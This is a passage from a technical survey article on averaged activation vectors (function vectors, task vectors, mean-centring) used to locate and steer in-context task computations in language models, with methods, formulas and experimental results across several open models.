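# Averaged activation vectors for locating and steering task computations in language models

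## Background: hidden activations, example prompts and interventions

A large language model given the text "big: small, hot: cold, early:" will usually continue with "late". The prompt never names the task, but the two example pairs are enough for the model to produce the opposite of a new word. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged a model's internal state over many such prompts, then added that average to the model's internal state while it processed a single new word without example pairs. In about a quarter of cases, the model answered with that word's opposite.

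"Averaged task vector" is a general name for any list of numbers that researchers make by averaging a model's internal activity over examples of one task. Researchers use these vectors to help locate where a model holds information about the task, and to steer the model, which means changing its output by adding a vector to its internal state as it runs. They disagree about how much the vectors reveal about the model, because a vector that works in one setting may not reflect a single, general representation of the task.

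### Inside a transformer

The models discussed here are transformers, which first split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for teaching non-experts how language models work inside. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (1,600 in the largest version of GPT-2), and a stack of layers then revises that vector step by step. The vector at one token position and one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters on which Todd and colleagues ran many of their experiments, has 28 layers, so it revises the vector for each token in a prompt 28 times.

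A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives; it adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. What one layer writes there stays until a later layer cancels it. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the state of the last token after layer ℓ is

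h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_ℓj

Here h_(ℓ−1) is the state after the previous layer, m_ℓ is the output of the current layer's multilayer perceptron, and a_ℓj is the output of the current layer's attention head j. All are vectors of the same length.

The multilayer perceptron is a small neural network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-J has 16 of them in each layer, 448 in all. As Elhage and colleagues describe it, a head computes a "value" vector from the state of each token it can reach, takes a weighted sum of those vectors, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix before adding the result to the residual stream of the receiving token. The weights determine which tokens the head draws from, and they are calculated separately from the information it moves, by comparing a "query" vector at the receiving position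 with a "key" vector at each source position.

The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. Much of the later experimental work depends on this, because it lets a researcher isolate one head's contribution, average it over many prompts and put the average into another run. It also makes sense to add contributions from heads in different layers, because they all write into the same vector space. Todd and colleagues justify this step with earlier evidence that swapping adjacent layers of a transformer changes little.

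A head can draw only on its own position and earlier ones, so in the opening example the activation at "small" cannot depend on "hot" or "early", which come later. Heads at the final colon can draw on the whole prompt. The model also computes its answer from this position, using an "unembedding" step that turns the last layer's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Anything the worked pairs contribute to the answer must therefore pass through the activations at the colon, which is why most researchers look there first.

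The colon is also useful because it is the same token in every task, so any difference in its activations between antonym prompts and translation prompts must come from elsewhere in the text. Other experiments use an arrow or, as in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a tab character. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, used interventions to confirm that task information from the separate examples collects at this last separator in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. The activation there also contains other information, including traces of the query word and of the answer being formed. Averaging over prompts with different queries reduces these traces.

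### Example prompts and their controls

In-context learning is the name for what the model does with the antonym prompt: it performs a task shown only by examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, credit the proposal to Brown and colleagues, who presented it in 2020 as an alternative to fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a particular task. An example prompt has the form

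(x_1, y_1), …, (x_N, y_N), x_q

with N pairs that all follow one rule and a query x_q whose answer y_q the model must supply. N is ten in most of the experiments by Todd and colleagues.

Two kinds of prompt serve as comparisons. A zero-shot prompt contains only the query, such as "early:", so a model might reasonably give almost any reply. A shuffled-label prompt keeps the examples but randomly reassigns their answers, as in "big: cold, hot: small, early:".

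According to Min and colleagues, examples convey the mapping from input to answer, the kind of inputs to expect, the range of possible answers and the layout of the text. A zero-shot prompt leaves out nearly all of this. If a vector improves the answers to zero-shot prompts, it may have supplied the rule, or little more than a hint that a single common adjective should come next. Shuffling the labels removes only the mapping, so an improvement on shuffled-label prompts is better evidence that the vector carries the rule. The information that remains after shuffling helps the model considerably. In tests by Todd and colleagues across six tasks, GPT-J answered 39% of shuffled-label prompts correctly, compared with 5.5% of zero-shot prompts. These tests counted only queries that the model could answer from ten correct pairs.

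Shuffling does not always hide the task. Min and colleagues tested six language models, each in two ways, on classification and multiple-choice datasets, replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones. Accuracy generally fell by no more than 5 percentage points. A model that sees film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" can guess that the task is to label the sentiment of the next review, even if the labels are wrong. Antonym prompts presumably reveal their task in the same way, since "big", "cold", "hot" and "small" suggest opposites in any order. The relevant measure in these experiments is therefore the gain over the shuffled baseline, and there is little room for gain on tasks with a few familiar labels.

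### Information present and information used

An activation can contain information that doesn't affect the model's output. Suppose a researcher records the activations at the final colon for thousands of prompts and trains a small classifier, or probe, to tell antonym prompts from translation prompts. If the probe succeeds, something in the activations correlates with the task, but the later layers may not use it. Bakalova and colleagues raise this objection to supervised probing. Researchers can address it by intervening, which means changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes too.

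Activation patching is the standard intervention. It overwrites some of the activations in one run with activations saved from another (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis. For the antonym task, it works as follows.

1. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt with correct pairs, and the researcher saves its activations.
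2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a prompt that lacks the relevant information, such as one with shuffled answers. The researcher notes how much probability the model gives to the right answer.
3. In the replacement run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one activation overwritten by its counterpart from the clean run. The researcher notes the probability of the right answer again.

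If the probability rises, the replacement activation carried enough information to restore the behaviour at least partly. In work on averaged task vectors, the replacement is often a mean over many clean runs, which tests the effect of what those runs have in common.

The procedure also works in reverse, where putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the original activations are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. Suppose either of two heads can produce the answer without the other. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run brings the answer back, but damaging one in a clean run has no effect because the other still produces the answer. If the answer needs both heads, damaging either one reveals its role, while restoring only one does not. Inserting a task vector into a prompt without examples tests sufficiency. Success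 shows that the vector can produce the behaviour, but not that the model depends on it when real examples are present.

The results of patching also depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds where the model stores the language of the text. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, and patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds the parts that determine which fact about the landmark to recall. Patching doesn't reveal anything that the two prompts share. If the corrupted prompt has shuffled labels, patching therefore finds components that carry the mapping but not those that handle layout or the range of answers.

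The activation saved from the clean run already contains everything that earlier layers contributed, so success at a particular layer does not prove that the model worked out the task at that layer.

The logit lens is the usual tool for reading an activation, as opposed to changing it. It applies the model's unembedding step to an activation from an earlier layer and ranks tokens by how strongly the activation promotes them. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT* and called it a "lens" because it shows only some of what an activation contains. Lincroft and colleagues add that a token at the top of the ranking in a middle layer may have disappeared by the last layer, and that information the model uses may never appear as a high-ranking token.

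### Where the idea came from

The idea that one vector could represent an operation predates transformers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues showed that arithmetic on word vectors captures some analogies. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Researchers later found directions in image generators that add a smile to a face. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) cite both as forerunners of their method, activation addition, in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They recorded a model's activations on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second set from the first, and added the difference to the residual stream while the model continued other text, which made the continuation warmer. Subramani and colleagues had already steered a language model with vectors in 2022, but they had to search for each vector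 by gradient descent, a form of numerical optimisation, whereas activation addition needs only one pair of prompts and a subtraction.

Todd and colleagues use antonyms to prove that a task vector cannot work by word-vector arithmetic alone. Suppose adding a fixed vector v to any word's vector gave the vector of its opposite. Then big + v = small and small + v = big. Combining the two gives big + 2v = big, so v = 0, and "big" and "small" would have the same vector. Yet inserting a single vector into a model's middle layers does make it produce antonyms in both directions. The nonlinear computation in later layers must therefore contribute, and Todd and colleagues regard the vector as a trigger for a procedure that the model carries out elsewhere.

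Todd and colleagues released their paper in October 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently reached much the same idea in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, and the two preprints came out on the same day, according to Todd and colleagues' project page. Hendel and colleagues used the whole hidden state at the arrow that ends a prompt. Todd and colleagues started with whole states too, but then summed the average outputs of a few attention heads and called the result a function vector.

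Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) coined the name "task vector" in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* for the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre. This vector has one number for every parameter, which can mean billions, and adding it to the weights changes the model's behavior on every prompt. Hendel and colleagues later used the same name for a vector of activations, with one number for each dimension of the residual stream. Inserting this vector leaves the weights unchanged and affects only the runs in which it is inserted. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge the clash in a footnote and say they kept the name because the two ideas have a similar motivation.

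## How the vectors are built and inserted

Methods for building and inserting an averaged task vector differ in which activations they average, what they subtract, and whether they add the result to the model's own activation or replace that activation with it.

### The layer average

The simplest construction is the layer average. For a task t, such as antonyms, the researcher collects a set P_t of example prompts with different pairs and different queries. The researcher runs the model on each prompt and records the residual stream at the last token after layer ℓ. The layer average is the mean of these states:

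h̄_ℓ(t) = (1/|P_t|) Σ_p h_ℓ(p)

The sum runs over the prompts p in P_t, and |P_t| is the number of prompts. Todd and colleagues test the vector by adding it to the last token's state after the same layer in a zero-shot prompt.

A toy case shows what the average keeps. Suppose a state has only three coordinates: a common part that all prompts share, a task part that the examples supply, and a word part that reflects the query. (Real states have thousands of coordinates, and different kinds of information overlap in them.) Three queries, each with and without examples, might give these states:

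| Query | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 2, 1) | (5, 0, 1) |
| B | (5, 2, −1) | (5, 0, −1) |
| C | (5, 2, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |
| Mean | (5, 2, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |

The word part differs from query to query, so averaging cancels it. The task part remains, and so does the common part, which is the largest number in the vector and is unrelated to the task.

How well the word part cancels depends on the choice and number of prompts. If all the queries are adjectives, anything the states share because of that stays in the average. If the word parts vary independently around zero, their mean shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so averaging over 100 prompts leaves a word part about a tenth the size of a typical single prompt's.

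Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, give the general version of this argument. They write each activation as

x_i = α_i f + b + v_i

where f is the vector for the behaviour of interest, α_i is its strength in example i, b is an offset common to all the model's activations, and v_i is everything peculiar to that example. With enough examples the v_i average out and the mean approaches αf + b. The offset b is not just a theoretical possibility. Earlier researchers had found that activations in GPT-2 Small cluster around a point away from zero, and Jorgensen and colleagues found the same in a range of open models.

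### The difference-in-means vector

Subtracting a second mean removes the common part. If A is a set of prompts that show the task and B is a contrasting set, the difference-in-means vector is

d_ℓ = (1/|A|) Σ_(p in A) h_ℓ(p) − (1/|B|) Σ_(p in B) h_ℓ(p)

In the toy case, the vector is (5, 2, 0) − (5, 0, 0) = (0, 2, 0), which contains only the task part. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this subtraction as a widely used way to estimate steering directions. The usual procedure computes one candidate vector for each layer and token position, then picks one.

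The vector's contents depend on the contrasting set, B. If B consists of zero-shot prompts, the vector keeps information about the prompt layout and the range of answers as well as the task. Using shuffled-label prompts instead removes the layout and answer range, leaving mostly the mapping from inputs to labels. Subtracting the mean over prompts for other tasks leaves whatever distinguishes this task from them.

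Some tasks, such as naming a country's capital, have no clear opposite in the way that "Love" has "Hate". Jorgensen and colleagues therefore estimate b as the mean activation on a sample of general training text and subtract that, a method they call mean-centring. On the six main tasks of Todd and colleagues, mean-centring the layer average raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15. Most of the gain came from country-capital and English-French, and the other four tasks improved slightly.

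Jorgensen and colleagues showed the effect of the offset by averaging GPT-2 XL activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then using the logit lens to list the top words for each average. Without centring, the top five words were the same for all three genres and included "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After centring, the top words included "enchanted" and "mystical" for fantasy, and "victorious" and "triumph" for sports.

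Centring did not help at every layer of GPT-J, and the size of the offset at a layer did not predict how much centring helped there. One fixed offset therefore explains only part of the result. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) applies the same subtraction to layer averages for input-output tasks.

### Adding a vector and replacing a state

Suppose the model processes a new zero-shot prompt, and the state at its last token is (5, 0, 1). A researcher could use the vectors from the toy case in three ways.

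| Operation | Resulting state |
|---|---|
| Add the raw mean (5, 2, 0) | (10, 2, 1) |
| Add the difference (0, 2, 0) | (5, 2, 1) |
| Replace the state with the raw mean | (5, 2, 0) |

Adding the difference gives exactly the state the model would have had if the prompt had contained examples. Adding the raw mean also supplies the task part, but it doubles the common part. This can weaken the effect, because transformers usually rescale a state to a standard size before the next component uses it. Doubling the common part reduces the task part from about 37% of the state's length, in (5, 2, 1), to about 20%, in (10, 2, 1).

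Replacement gives the state the right common and task parts but deletes the word part, and it does this at only one position. In the prompt "early:", the researcher overwrites the state at the colon and leaves the state at "early" alone. Attention heads in later layers can still carry information from "early" to the colon, so the model can recover the word and apply the task to it. This works only if enough layers remain after the replacement. If the state were replaced after the last layer, no heads would remain to carry that information, and the output would depend entirely on the inserted state.

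Hendel and colleagues use replacement to build and test their task vector, which comes from a single prompt:

1. Write an example prompt that ends in a dummy query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Run the model and save the state at the final arrow after layer L. This state is the task vector, θ.
3. Start a new run on the real query alone, such as "Corn →", and overwrite the state at the arrow after layer L with θ.
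4. Let the remaining layers produce the answer.

The dummy query keeps information about the real query out of θ. In the first L layers, attention heads at the arrow can attend to the query as well as the examples, so if the prompt contained the real query, θ might already include part of its answer. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query, but the resulting vectors performed poorly. The second run contains no examples, so the remaining layers must get the task from θ.

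This method does not average over prompts, so θ keeps some information about its dummy query. In the toy case, θ might be (5, 2, −1) instead of (5, 2, 0). The models still answered the real query most of the time, so this information cannot generally outweigh what later layers take from the real query's token.

### The function vector

A layer average and a task vector both contain everything in the residual stream at one position, while the function vector of Todd and colleagues contains only the output of a few attention heads. Building a function vector takes four steps.

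**Mean output of each head.** For head j in layer ℓ, average the head's output at the last token over the example prompts:

ā_ℓj(t) = (1/|P_t|) Σ_p a_ℓj(p)

Todd and colleagues used 100 prompts per task.

**Causal indirect effect.** Patch this mean over the head's own output while the model processes a shuffled-label prompt p̃ whose right answer is y. The causal indirect effect (CIE) is the resulting change in the probability of that answer:

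CIE_ℓj(p̃) = P(y | p̃, with a_ℓj replaced by ā_ℓj(t)) − P(y | p̃)

If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the effect is 0.15. A negative value means that the replacement made the right answer less likely.

**Average indirect effect.** Average the CIE over the shuffled prompts for each task, and then over the tasks in a set T:

AIE_ℓj = (1/|T|) Σ_t (1/|P̃_t|) Σ_p̃ CIE_ℓj(p̃)

Suppose a head's effects on three antonym prompts are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10, for a mean of 0.10, and its mean effect on country-capital prompts is 0.02. Its average indirect effect (AIE) over the two tasks is then 0.06. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks. They included a task only if the model did better with ten examples than it would by always giving the most common answer.

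**Sum.** Rank the heads by AIE, take the top ones as the set 𝒜, and add up their mean outputs for the task:

v_t = Σ_((ℓ,j) in 𝒜) ā_ℓj(t)

The heads in 𝒜 are the same for every task, but their mean outputs differ between tasks. Todd and colleagues used 10 heads for GPT-J, 20 for Llama 2 7B, 50 for Llama 2 13B and GPT-NeoX, and 100 for Llama 2 70B, which is about 2–3% of the heads in each model. They chose 10 for GPT-J because accuracy on most tasks levelled off at about that number, although more heads helped on some.

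Todd and colleagues insert the vector by adding it to the last token's state at one layer, h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + v_t. They usually choose a layer about a third of the way through the model, such as layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 in the largest Llama 2. Adding a vector leaves the word part of the state in place. Because v_t excludes the output of the multilayer perceptrons and most heads, it lacks much of the common part that a layer average would include.

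Averaging the effect over tasks favours heads that help with many of them. A head that raises the right answer's probability by 0.18 on one task and has no effect on the other 17 gets an AIE of 0.01, so it ranks below a head that adds 0.02 on every task. Wang and colleagues avoid this by computing the AIE separately for each task. They also sum the heads' outputs on a single prompt instead of their mean outputs over many prompts. This gives each prompt its own function vector and lets them study how the prompt's examples contribute to it.

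*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) measures the rise in probability on zero-shot prompts instead of shuffled ones, and keeps the top ten heads in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. This test is less specific, since a head can help on a zero-shot prompt without carrying the rule. The highest-scoring heads were in the middle to late layers, whereas those that Todd and colleagues found in GPT-J are mostly in the early-middle layers. The tasks also differed, so the test prompts may not explain the difference in layers.

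Other researchers train a vector by gradient descent instead of averaging, or let it vary with the query.

### Layer, strength and other choices

The formulas leave several decisions to the experimenter, and each can change the result.

Most experiments insert the vector at the last token of the prompt. For longer outputs, Todd and colleagues also add it at each token the model generates.

A researcher can multiply the vector by a number α before adding it. An α that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large makes the text incoherent. Suitable values vary widely. Jorgensen and colleagues used 60 at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small to change the genre of a story, and 3 at layer 25 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests strengths on 20 prompts not used to build the vectors and takes the largest at which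 at least 90% of responses remain coherent at every candidate layer. This rule does not consider whether the steering succeeds. It gave half the typical size of the residual stream for Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and a quarter for Gemma.

Todd and colleagues average only over prompts that the model answers correctly, because the activations from a failed prompt may not encode the task. They filter the test queries in the same way, so their accuracies measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector restores. When they dropped this filter, accuracy fell only slightly, and only on a few tasks.

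If the right answer has several tokens, Todd and colleagues score only the first. Such strict scoring can mark valid answers wrong. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) examined 41 antonym queries that their method had got wrong. In 26 of them, the model had produced a synonym of the expected word, such as "bad" for "evil", or a prefix such as "un" that could begin a valid antonym. Counting these as correct would raise accuracy to 96%.

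The choice of layer usually matters most, but reporting the best-scoring layer can inflate the result. Suppose a vector has a true accuracy of 40% at every one of 28 layers, and a researcher tests each layer on 100 prompts. Each measurement then has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 50%. If the researcher also tried five strengths at each layer, the best of the 140 combinations would score about 53%. In practice, the inflation is smaller because the layers are tested on the same prompts, so errors at neighbouring layers are correlated. Choosing the best score still biases the result upward, and the bias grows with the number of settings tried.

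*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this kind of inflation for classifiers applied to the activations of models trained on recordings of brain activity. Choosing the layer on separate validation data instead of the test data lowered the best reported score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer had appeared to beat the model's output only because the layer was chosen on the test data. The amounts may differ for steering language models, but the cause is the same.

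Choosing the settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another keeps tuning from inflating the scores. Hendel and colleagues choose the layer L on a development set. Todd and colleagues use roughly the same relative depth in every model, which leaves less room for tuning, although they picked that depth because it worked well. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* searches over every layer and all the other settings, so keeping the two sets of prompts separate matters more for its best scores.

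### Choosing heads with less computation

Measuring the AIE is slow because each head needs its own run. For GPT-J, 448 heads, 25 shuffled prompts and 18 tasks come to 201,600 patched runs. Gradients offer a shortcut. A backward pass through the model shows how sensitive the answer is to a small change in every head's output at once. Multiplying that sensitivity by the difference between the head's mean output and its current output gives an estimate of the effect:

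CIE_ℓj ≈ (ā_ℓj − a_ℓj) · ∂P(y)/∂a_ℓj

This method, attribution patching, needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many heads there are, according to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026). The estimate assumes the model responds linearly between the two outputs, so it can be wrong when the replacement is a large change. A more exact version takes small steps between the two outputs for each head, with one backward pass per step. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) estimates about 25 days on one graphics processor for its experiment. That paper proposes a correction for curvature that needs only two backward passes per prompt.

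Pham and colleagues use a different backward method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score of the answer and works back through the model, dividing the score among the components that contributed to it, with special rules for steps where plain gradients are noisy. They applied it to prompts that state the task as an instruction instead of showing examples. In "Predict the country of the capital city", for instance, the word "country" defines the task. A head's importance is the relevance that reaches such words through its attention from the last token S:

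ρ_h = Σ_(j in J) max(R(A_Sj), 0)

Here J is the set of task-defining words, A_Sj is the head's attention weight from the last token to word j, and R is the relevance of that weight to the answer.

The experiments used 20 heads in each of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and inserted the heads' mean outputs into zero-shot prompts. The new selection method raised average accuracy by up to 0.194 over selection by average indirect effect (AIE). It was also about 500 times faster, processing an average of 1,339 samples a minute, compared with 3 for AIE.

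Unlike the gain in speed, the gain in accuracy appears only when one set of heads must serve all the tasks. When Pham and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, AIE did about as well as relevance. With a single set, capitalisation and translation worked to a meaningful degree only with heads chosen by relevance, probably because averaging over tasks pushes specialised heads down the AIE ranking. The relevance method also needs a person to mark the task-defining words in each instruction, and a prompt made only of example pairs has no such words.

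Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, choose heads without measuring their effect on the answer at all. They first estimate what each head writes on average at a colon in ordinary text. They then subtract this baseline, ẑ_ℓj(:), from the head's mean output at the final colon of the task's example prompts:

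r_ℓj(t) = ā_ℓj(t) − ẑ_ℓj(:)

This applies the idea of mean-centring to single heads. The method selects the heads with the longest vectors r, which are those that depart furthest from their usual behaviour. It doesn't need shuffled prompts or correct answers. Once the baseline exists, each example prompt requires one forward pass, while computing the AIE on GPT-J takes 448 patched passes for every shuffled prompt.

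The method therefore differs from that of Todd and colleagues in its choice of heads and in subtracting a baseline from their outputs. Adler and colleagues tested every combination of these choices on Gemma-2 2B. They built each vector from 20 word pairs, tested it on 40 others, and repeated this for three splits of the data. They chose the layer and strength in one search and then kept them fixed, so that no combination benefited from separate tuning. The table gives the share of zero-shot queries that the model answered correctly.

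| Task | Heads by AIE, plain mean | Heads by AIE, baseline subtracted | Heads by departure, plain mean | Heads by departure, baseline subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
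| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Subtracting the baseline improved vectors built from heads chosen by AIE, by 0.20 on average, but slightly hurt those built from heads chosen by departure. Neither selection method is reliable alone. Departure fails completely on capitals and currencies, and AIE does badly on translation. The two methods share only two or three heads out of ten on any task, with AIE selecting from layers 12–15 and departure from layers 6–9. On GPT-J they share between four and seven heads, and the resulting vectors work equally well on all three tasks tested. Because two quite different sets of heads can produce the same behaviour, it is risky to treat either set as the location of the task in the model.

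Part of the disagreement may come from noise in the AIE. Adler and colleagues found more noise on tasks where the model could guess the answer despite the shuffled labels. On shuffled antonym prompts, Gemma-2 2B already assigned the right answer an average probability of 0.35, compared with 0.04 for translation. The measure is still fairly reproducible, since Adler and colleagues recovered seven or eight of the ten heads published by Todd and colleagues when they recomputed it on GPT-J for three individual tasks.

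### Choosing heads by their effect on particular answers

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separately scores two roles that a single "importance" score can combine. In a sentiment task, one head might favour "positive" and "negative" over all other words, which narrows the range of answers without choosing between them. Another might favour the correct label over the incorrect one. The method scores the first role by how closely a head's output aligns with the space spanned by the label words, and the second by how closely it aligns with the direction from wrong labels to right ones. Checking only whether a head raises the score of the right answer would confuse the two roles, because a head that promotes every label also promotes the right one.

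Heads can also suppress the right answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three small Pythia models four labelled pairs of numbers and asked for the label of a fifth pair, under two families of rules. Wang first selected heads whose contribution to the answer depended on the example labels, then changed the rule while keeping the query fixed to see how each head affected the right label. Across the six combinations of model and rule family, Wang classified 54 heads as "writers", which support the right label, and 27 as "cancellers", which suppress it, counting a head once for each combination in which it appeared.

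Wang fixed which heads were writers and which were cancellers before testing them on 500 new prompts per combination. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model, on one rule family, removing the writers lowered the log-probability advantage of the right label by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both changed almost nothing, so measuring only the combined effect would have made these heads seem unimportant.

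The models did poorly on these tasks, so stronger models may behave differently. Before the cancellers were removed, the smallest model chose correctly between two labels 54.6% of the time. The result still matters for selecting heads. Ranking by AIE selects the heads with the largest positive effects, so it leaves out cancellers. Ranking by how far a head departs from its average ignores the direction of the effect and could include them. A head's role also depends on the task, since the group of cancellers from one of the number tasks supported correct answers on antonym prompts.

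A further approach ranks heads by how similar their outputs remain when the same task appears in different formats.

### Spreading the insertion over many heads

A function vector combines the outputs of attention heads from different layers and inserts them at a single layer. For GPT-J, nine of the ten heads lie in layers 8 to 15 and the other is in layer 24, but Todd and colleagues add the sum of their mean outputs at layer 9. The alternative is to insert each head's mean output where that head normally writes, which also removes the need to choose a layer.

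Todd and colleagues tested separate insertion on GPT-J and found little difference from using the summed vector. On zero-shot prompts, separate insertion did worse on English-French, better on past tense, and about the same on the other four tasks. It did better in later experiments on other models. Pham and colleagues found it more accurate in all three of their models, by as much as 0.156, regardless of how they chose the heads. Adler and colleagues tested Gemma-2 2B and found an average accuracy of 0.570 with separate insertion and 0.442 with the summed vector.

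Pham and colleagues suggest that separate insertion works better because the model's knowledge and functions are spread over many components. Summing could also do damage by moving outputs to the wrong depth, but evidence from Gemma-2 2B counts against this as the main cause. In Adler and colleagues' tests, summing reduced accuracy by 0.125 for heads chosen by AIE and by 0.130 for heads chosen by departure, although the AIE heads were much further from the insertion layer.

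The summed vector still helps locate where a model uses task information. A researcher can insert it one layer at a time and see where it stops working, which in GPT-J is about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Separate insertion cannot show this because it acts on several layers at once.

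## Insertion experiments and their repetition on other models

Todd et al. and Hendel et al. ran the original insertion experiments on open models released between 2021 and 2023. Other researchers have since tried the same insertions on dozens of newer models, and the results vary widely across models and tasks.

### Function vectors in GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Llama 2

Todd and colleagues assembled more than 40 tasks, including some where the answer does not appear in the prompt, such as antonyms, and others where the model must pick the answer out of the prompt, such as naming the only fruit in a list of animals. They tested GPT-J, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and three sizes of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion), and reported their main results on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, country to capital, English to French, past tense and plurals. They counted a trial as correct if the model's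 top-ranked token was the right answer.

| Model | Vector added | Zero-shot accuracy | Shuffled-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-J | Layer average | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-J | Function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | None | 6.7% | 32.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | Function vector | 57.1% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 8.2% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 83.8% | 96.5% |

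On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the function vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B.

For GPT-J, adding the function vector raised accuracy by about 52 percentage points on both shuffled-label and zero-shot prompts. The gain on shuffled-label prompts shows that the vector supplied more than the layout and the range of answers. The layer average added 40 points on shuffled-label prompts but only 4 on zero-shot prompts.

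The 9.5% probably understates what a layer average can do, because Todd and colleagues made this comparison at layer 9, which suits function vectors. At layer 15, Jorgensen and colleagues' plain averages scored 29.2% on the same six tasks, still only about half the function vector's score.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In one set of zero-shot runs on GPT-J, the function vector scored 83.2% on naming a country's capital and 70.5% on capitalisation, but between 44% and 49% on antonyms, plurals and translation into French, and only 19.7% on the past tense. It had little effect on four of the additional tasks: putting a first letter in lower case, naming an athlete's sport, giving a synonym and judging sentiment.

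All the scores in the table count only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples. If a model answers 80 of 100 queries correctly this way, a score of 57.5% means that the vector produced right answers to 46 of those 80. This filter barely affects accuracy, but the scores don't show how good the model is at the task, since a weak model and a strong one can both score 57.5%. Todd and colleagues also left out tasks on which examples did not help the model, so their results cannot show whether a vector would help there.

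### Task vectors and conflicting examples

Hendel and colleagues used 18 tasks with single-token answers, covering translation, grammar, factual knowledge and simple operations on letters. They tested seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters: GPT-J, three sizes of Pythia and three of the original LLaMA. For each model and task, they compared ordinary in-context learning, the query alone, and the query with a task vector inserted. On average, the task vector kept 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the query alone reached 10–20%.

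These experiments did not filter the queries, so accuracy with the vector can be compared with accuracy with real examples. In LLaMA 13B, the vector raised past-tense accuracy from 0.01 to 1.00, compared with 0.98 for real examples. Finding the previous letter of the alphabet was harder, with an accuracy of 0.34 with the vector and 0.50 with examples. The smallest Pythia model did almost as well with the vector as with examples when translating Spanish into English (0.76 and 0.82), but far worse when translating English into Spanish (0.26 and 0.76). On a few tasks, models did well with neither a vector nor examples. LLaMA 30B, for instance, picked the first letter from a list with an accuracy of 0.96.

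Both papers tested GPT-J. Hendel and colleagues' task vector from a single prompt gave 0.72 on capitals, against 0.80 with examples, while the layer averages of Todd and colleagues barely worked on zero-shot prompts. Hendel and colleagues also replaced the model's state instead of adding to it, and they tuned the layer. These two differences probably matter more than averaging, which seems unlikely to be the cause.

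In a normal run, the last token can still use the examples after the layer where the task vector forms. To test whether it does, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task, such as turning verbs into the past tense, and overwrote the state at the final arrow with a vector from another task, such as turning verbs into "-ing" forms. Both tasks take the same inputs, so the answer shows whether the model followed the examples or the vector.

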